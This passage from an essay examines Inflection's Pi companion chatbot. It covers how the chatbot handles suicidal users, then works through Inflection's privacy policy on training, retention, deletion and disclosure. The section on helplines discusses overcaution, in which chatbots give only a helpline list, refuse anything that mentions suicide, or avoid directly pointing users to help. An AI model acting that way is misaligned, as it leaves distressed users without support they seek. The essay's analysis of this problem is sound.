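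Liao and colleagues didn't test Pi, and their figures for Character.AI and Replika may not apply to it. Another AI model graded the conversations, using definitions that six experts had reviewed, and all the simulated users were based on people in Singapore. Still, Pi needs this kind of test, which would show whether it really connects a worrying remark with a question ten messages later.

### When a helpline feels like rejection

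News coverage gives companies a strong reason to make their chatbots cautious. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases in which someone had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. ChatGPT featured in 51 of the articles and Character.AI in ten. Of the 61 reports with complete information on severity, 35 described a death by suicide.

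Chung and colleagues stress that the articles can't establish that chatbots caused these harms. Most of the evidence was chat logs or screenshots, and police or medical documents were rare. The review also can't show how common such cases are, because journalists tend to cover the worst ones and several articles can be about the same person. A company could still worry about being named in such coverage, even without proof that its chatbot caused harm.

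The safest reply for the company may then be a list of helplines and nothing else, which passes the test White cites. But some of the chatbot users Siddals and colleagues interviewed felt rejected by replies like this.

People who favour the cautious reply would call an answer safe if it gives no harmful information and directs the user to someone trained to help. They have a good case, because a mistake could be fatal and the chatbot has only what the user has typed to go on. Moore and colleagues similarly conclude that the stakes of using chatbots as therapists outweigh the justifications. Comfort from the chatbot might also make the user less inclined to call anyone, an effect Public Citizen fears in lonely users.

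A distressed user may judge safety by whether the conversation continues, especially if they aren't ready to speak to a stranger. Ateev Mehrotra of Brown University, who co-wrote a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, also opposes blanket refusal. He said in FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* that refusing anything containing the word "suicide" is "not what we want". Caution can even stop a chatbot from directing people to help. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT tended not to answer directly when asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

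Liao and colleagues use a standard that covers both support and safety. They count as protective listening without judgement, arguing against suicidal thoughts, helping the person feel calmer, encouraging contact with other people, and providing referrals and safety resources. They also warn that a conversation with no harmful behaviour may still provide inadequate support. By this standard, a response that only lists helplines avoids harm but omits most of the other protective behaviours.

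Pi could avoid much of the conflict between support and safety by refusing dangerous information without ending the conversation. It could give the local helpline and ask whether the user feels able to call it. Inflection's protocol is closer to this than to a bare list of helplines, because Pi is supposed to acknowledge the person's distress first. Pausing the conversation is harder to defend, because although it could help when the conversation is making matters worse, it could also cut someone off just after they have admitted how bad things are.

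California's reporting rules may encourage the more abrupt approach. Operators will have to describe their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, that covers kind responses as well as dangerous ones. Inflection could test both approaches by comparing how often users open the helpline page when Pi keeps talking and when it pauses.

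## What happens to what users tell Pi

When Pi launched, Suleyman told Kahn that it would be "a private place to think", and he told Griffith, as the NZ Herald reported, that Inflection used no personally identifiable information to train its model. He also expected Inflection to charge for Pi eventually, because a company whose users pay has less reason to sell their data or attention.

A conversation can be private in several senses. It can be secret from people the user knows, such as a spouse, friends or a boss. A company can also limit its own use of the conversation, for example by not training on it. A therapist goes further and owes clients a legal duty of confidentiality. The App Store reviewer who had hidden from almost everyone that they heard voices mainly needed secrecy from people they knew, and Pi offers a good deal of that. Inflection's limits on its own use are much looser,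 and its published terms don't offer a therapist's confidentiality.

### What Inflection collects and infers

Privacy policies remain the core resource for people who want to know what happens to their chats, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). Under Inflection AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company collects whatever users type or say to Pi, including audio, along with details of their device, their general location and what they click on. If they agree, it may also collect their precise location and read the contacts, emails, calendar and documents in a linked account, such as a Google account. It may also gather public information about them, such as social media posts. The company's help page *How is my data used* tells users that "Pi only knows what you share". That may be true of Pi, but the policy allows the company to collect information that users haven't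 shared with Pi.

Inflection may also use inputs to infer a user's "emotional state, tone, sentiments, or other characteristics". Users can stop it from inferring emotions from their voice, but the policy mentions no such choice for text. A companion needs to make some of these inferences to tell when someone is upset. The harder question is whether Inflection stores them and how it uses them.

Inflection's privacy policy doesn't rule out using inferences about users' emotions for marketing. A table for European users lists the data Inflection may use for each purpose, and the entry for marketing messages includes "Information We Derive", the category that covers emotional inferences. The same five categories appear under every purpose, so this is probably legal caution rather than a plan to send people marketing based on their mood. Inflection is stricter with its customers, whom it forbids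 to infer people's emotions in workplaces or schools except for medical or safety reasons.

Some of this wording is recent. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) compares the policy's April and June versions, using a machine-generated summary that nobody had checked. It lists voice recordings, precise location, contacts, calendars and emotional inference as newly explicit in the June version. The new wording may not reflect new practices. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) had already disclosed in December that the company's training datasets might include users' voice recordings.

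### Training on conversations

Inflection now uses what people tell Pi to train its models unless they opt out in their account settings. A company can remove names from chats before training on them, so this doesn't flatly contradict Suleyman's assurance. Inflection still says it doesn't intend to train on personal information, although some may be included incidentally. But its European table lists the information users provide, including their inputs, as personal information it may process for training. Voice recordings are also hard to anonymise, since a voice can identify the speaker. People who trusted Pi because of what Suleyman said in 2023 may want to check the setting.

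*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, found that all the major providers it examined required users to opt out. The default matters more for Pi than for a chatbot used mostly for work such as spreadsheets. Pi may also have been slow to make the choice clear. A study by Incogni, which sells data-removal services, listed ChatGPT, Copilot, Le Chat and Grok as having an explicit opt-out, but not Pi, according to Dataconomy. Incogni also ranked Inflection and Google's Gemini last for transparency, according to BGR's *Which AI Protects Your Privacy The Best*.

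People can't easily find out whether Inflection has trained on their data. Dincer, a technology law researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, described one attempt in an August 2024 letter to California's privacy regulator. Researchers from three universities had asked seven AI companies for any of their own personal information used in training. Inflection first referred them to its privacy policy, then told them to type their name and an export command into Pi. They received no data from Inflection. Only Microsoft sent any files, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Microsoft had trained on them.

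Dincer's group believed California law entitled them to an answer, but they were also asking the regulator to confirm this, so the lack of one doesn't establish that Inflection broke the law. Without an answer, though, a user couldn't tell from a record of their chats with Pi which ones Inflection had used for training.

### What happens to a deleted message

Suppose a user tells Pi by voice that their marriage is failing. Pi replies that it must hurt to see a marriage fail after twelve years. The next morning, the user deletes the message.

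A deleted message disappears from the conversation history immediately. Inflection's own copy counts as an input, and the company generally keeps inputs for at most 15 days after "user deletion". That phrase presumably covers deleting single messages as well as whole accounts, but the policy doesn't specify this. Inflection can keep inputs longer to deal with fraud, abuse or security problems, to meet a legal requirement, or for financial records. *Position* describes similarly broad security exceptions at all the major providers.

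Inflection keeps outputs, including Pi's replies, indefinitely. According to the policy, outputs may reproduce personal information from inputs. If a user writes about a marriage failing after twelve years, their own words may be gone a month later while Inflection still has Pi's sentence about it. The policy doesn't specify whether the company separates stored outputs from the user's name, so it's unclear how easily anyone could connect that sentence to the user.

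Under section 4 of its terms of service, Inflection keeps outputs for two "limited purposes". The first is operating the service, which includes obeying the law, protecting users and enforcing its policies. The second is improving its services and developing new ones, which includes analysing conversations for ideas, evaluating performance, and training both the models behind Inflection's services and "other generative or other AI models". These purposes cover most things an AI company would want to do with a conversation, though they would not easily cover selling part of it to an advertiser.

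Under the same section, users own their inputs and outputs but grant Inflection a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use them for these purposes. The licence continues after a user closes their account. In practice, the licence matters most for outputs, since Inflection can't use an input it has deleted. The training opt-out presumably applies to outputs too, though neither document makes this clear. Inflection also doesn't promise to remove anything a model learned before the user opted out.

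If Inflection inferred that the user was distressed, that inference is a separate record from the message. The 15-day rule covers only inputs, and Inflection keeps personal information associated with an account for as long as the account is active, so the inference could be kept longer than the message it was based on.

There is a decent argument for keeping some outputs. If Pi gave someone dangerous advice, Inflection would need a record of the reply to investigate, and the person's family might need it too. But keeping replies for a fixed period of a few years would be enough for that, and Inflection wouldn't have to store every reply from people's personal conversations forever.

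Inflection tells users in its help centre article *How do I delete my Pi account and all my data?* that deleting an account "removes everything" and that they can't delete only part of their data. But under the privacy policy, users can delete individual messages and Inflection keeps outputs indefinitely. A user who read only the help article would reasonably think that nothing remained after deletion.

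Deleting an account has become easier. A critical 2023 blog post, flyingpenguin's *Suspicious Errors and Omissions in Inflection’s Generative PI.AI Privacy Policy and TOS*, quotes an early policy that required users to contact Inflection to have an account deleted, and the blogger had trouble finding the contact details. Users can now delete their account themselves in the settings or by typing "!delete" in the chat.

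### Who else may see a conversation

Inflection says it doesn't sell personal information or use it for targeted advertising, as US state privacy laws define those terms. This fits what Suleyman wanted in 2023, and it's a real restriction on a company that holds such intimate data. But Inflection does make personal information available to outside vendors for services such as hosting, content moderation, marketing and customer support.

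Some Inflection staff may also read conversations. Inflection AI's *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy* (2025) describes automated systems that look for harmful content in several areas, including mental health. Pi can't detect a crisis without some automated reading. If a user flags something, Pi's support team may review it and can then restrict content or suspend the account. The user is the person most likely to flag a message in a private chat, so this review should seldom come as a surprise. But Inflection also says it uses "human review to monitor activity", and doesn't state that staff read only what users flag.

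The failing marriage might also end in a divorce case. Inflection's policy covers disclosure to law enforcement and "Individuals Involved in Legal Proceedings". The company will disclose personal information when it believes this is "in accordance with, or required by" law or legal process. This is broader than disclosing only what a court compels, and the policy makes no exception for emotional conversations. Whether a court would give such chats special protection is a question of law that the policy can't settle.

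Unlike Pi, a psychologist such as Stanford's Miner answers to a licensing board, and a client whose secrets he revealed could complain to it. Inflection is honest in telling users that Pi is no substitute for professional advice, but this also means that the company isn't taking on a professional's duties. Its terms send most privacy claims to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of first accepting them. Under those terms, a user whose account of a failing marriage leaked could recover at most $100 in direct damages, except in cases of gross negligence, fraud, intentional misconduct or other cases where the law forbids such a limit.

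### Remembering without keeping everything

Users want Pi to remember what they tell it. One App Store reviewer deleted the app partly because it forgot their name. Someone who has told Pi about a bereavement shouldn't have to explain it again every week, and a companion with no memory would be worse at noticing that a user had been low for a month.

The argument for keeping less data is that nobody can steal, demand in court or sell in a takeover what a company no longer has. This conflicts less than it seems to with users' complaints that Pi forgets. Those users want Pi to use what they have told it in later conversations. They aren't asking Inflection to keep Pi's replies after they have deleted their own messages, or to train other models on them. Inflection could give Pi a long memory for what users want it to know and still set a short limit on how long it keeps anything they delete.

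Pi may summarise earlier messages when a chat becomes very long, according to Inflection AI's *Why does Pi seem to forget earlier messages?* If Pi has already summarised the remark about the marriage, deleting the original might not remove it from the summary, and neither the help page nor the privacy policy addresses this. The notes in Pi Journeys are a better model, because users can read and edit them.

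### People who never signed up

Inflection's policy covers information that users share about other people, such as the spouse in the example, who may never have heard of Pi. The company needs only the user's permission to access contacts and emails that contain other people's details. Pi Journeys depends on this kind of information because its tools, according to Inflection AI, take users' contacts and relationships into account.

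Inflection's terms require users to guarantee that they have all the "rights, permissions and consents" needed for what they tell Pi. People who complain about a spouse have almost never asked the spouse for permission. Users also agree to cover Inflection's losses if another person brings a claim over that content, which protects the company but not the spouse.

Inflection AI (2025) says that when people's details appear in training data from outside its products, such as public web pages and licensed datasets, it doesn't try to identify them, build profiles of them or sell their information. It also trains its models not to repeat private individuals' personal information from this data. The privacy policy covers what users say about other people in conversation. It too rules out selling personal information, but it doesn't rule out building profiles of these people. A spouse whom a user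 discusses may have a legal right to ask for deletion, depending on where they live, but would first have to know that the conversation had taken place.

Requiring consent from everyone a user mentions would be unreasonable. People have always complained about their families to friends and in diaries, and a companion that refused to discuss other people couldn't help a user whose marriage is failing. But conversations with Pi, unlike diaries, can be used to train a commercial model. Inflection could exclude details about other people from training by default, which would protect the spouse while still letting the user talk about the marriage.

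### When the company changes or the user leaves

At the time of its Microsoft deal in March 2024, Inflection promised users more privacy than its current policy does. It announced that its privacy policies were unchanged and that "no data will be shared with any third parties without users' explicit consent". Most readers would have taken this to mean that Microsoft wouldn't get their chats, and there is no evidence that Microsoft did. But the current policy lets Inflection disclose information to vendors and authorities without asking each user, and disclose personal information during a merger or asset sale, or while negotiating one. Users therefore can't rely on the 2024 promise if another company buys Inflection.

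Five months after the deal, Inflection let users export their conversations. White, in *The Future of Pi*, announced a searchable plain-text export with digital signatures, so that another chatbot could verify the file. Inflection developed the idea with the Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that helps people move data between services. The nonprofit's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) draws a comparison with email, arguing that people may one day have 10 or 20 years of history with an AI and should be able to keep it when a service changes or they stop paying. The argument applies especially well to Pi's users, because Inflection had come close to phasing out the consumer version.

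Today users can download their whole history but not individual chats, according to Inflection AI's *How do I copy, export, or share a conversation safely?*. The company advises them to remove personal information before sharing the file. This is sensible but could take a long time for someone who has confided in Pi for years. Exporting only makes a copy, so a user who moves to another chatbot must also delete their Pi account. Even then, Inflection keeps Pi's side of the conversation.
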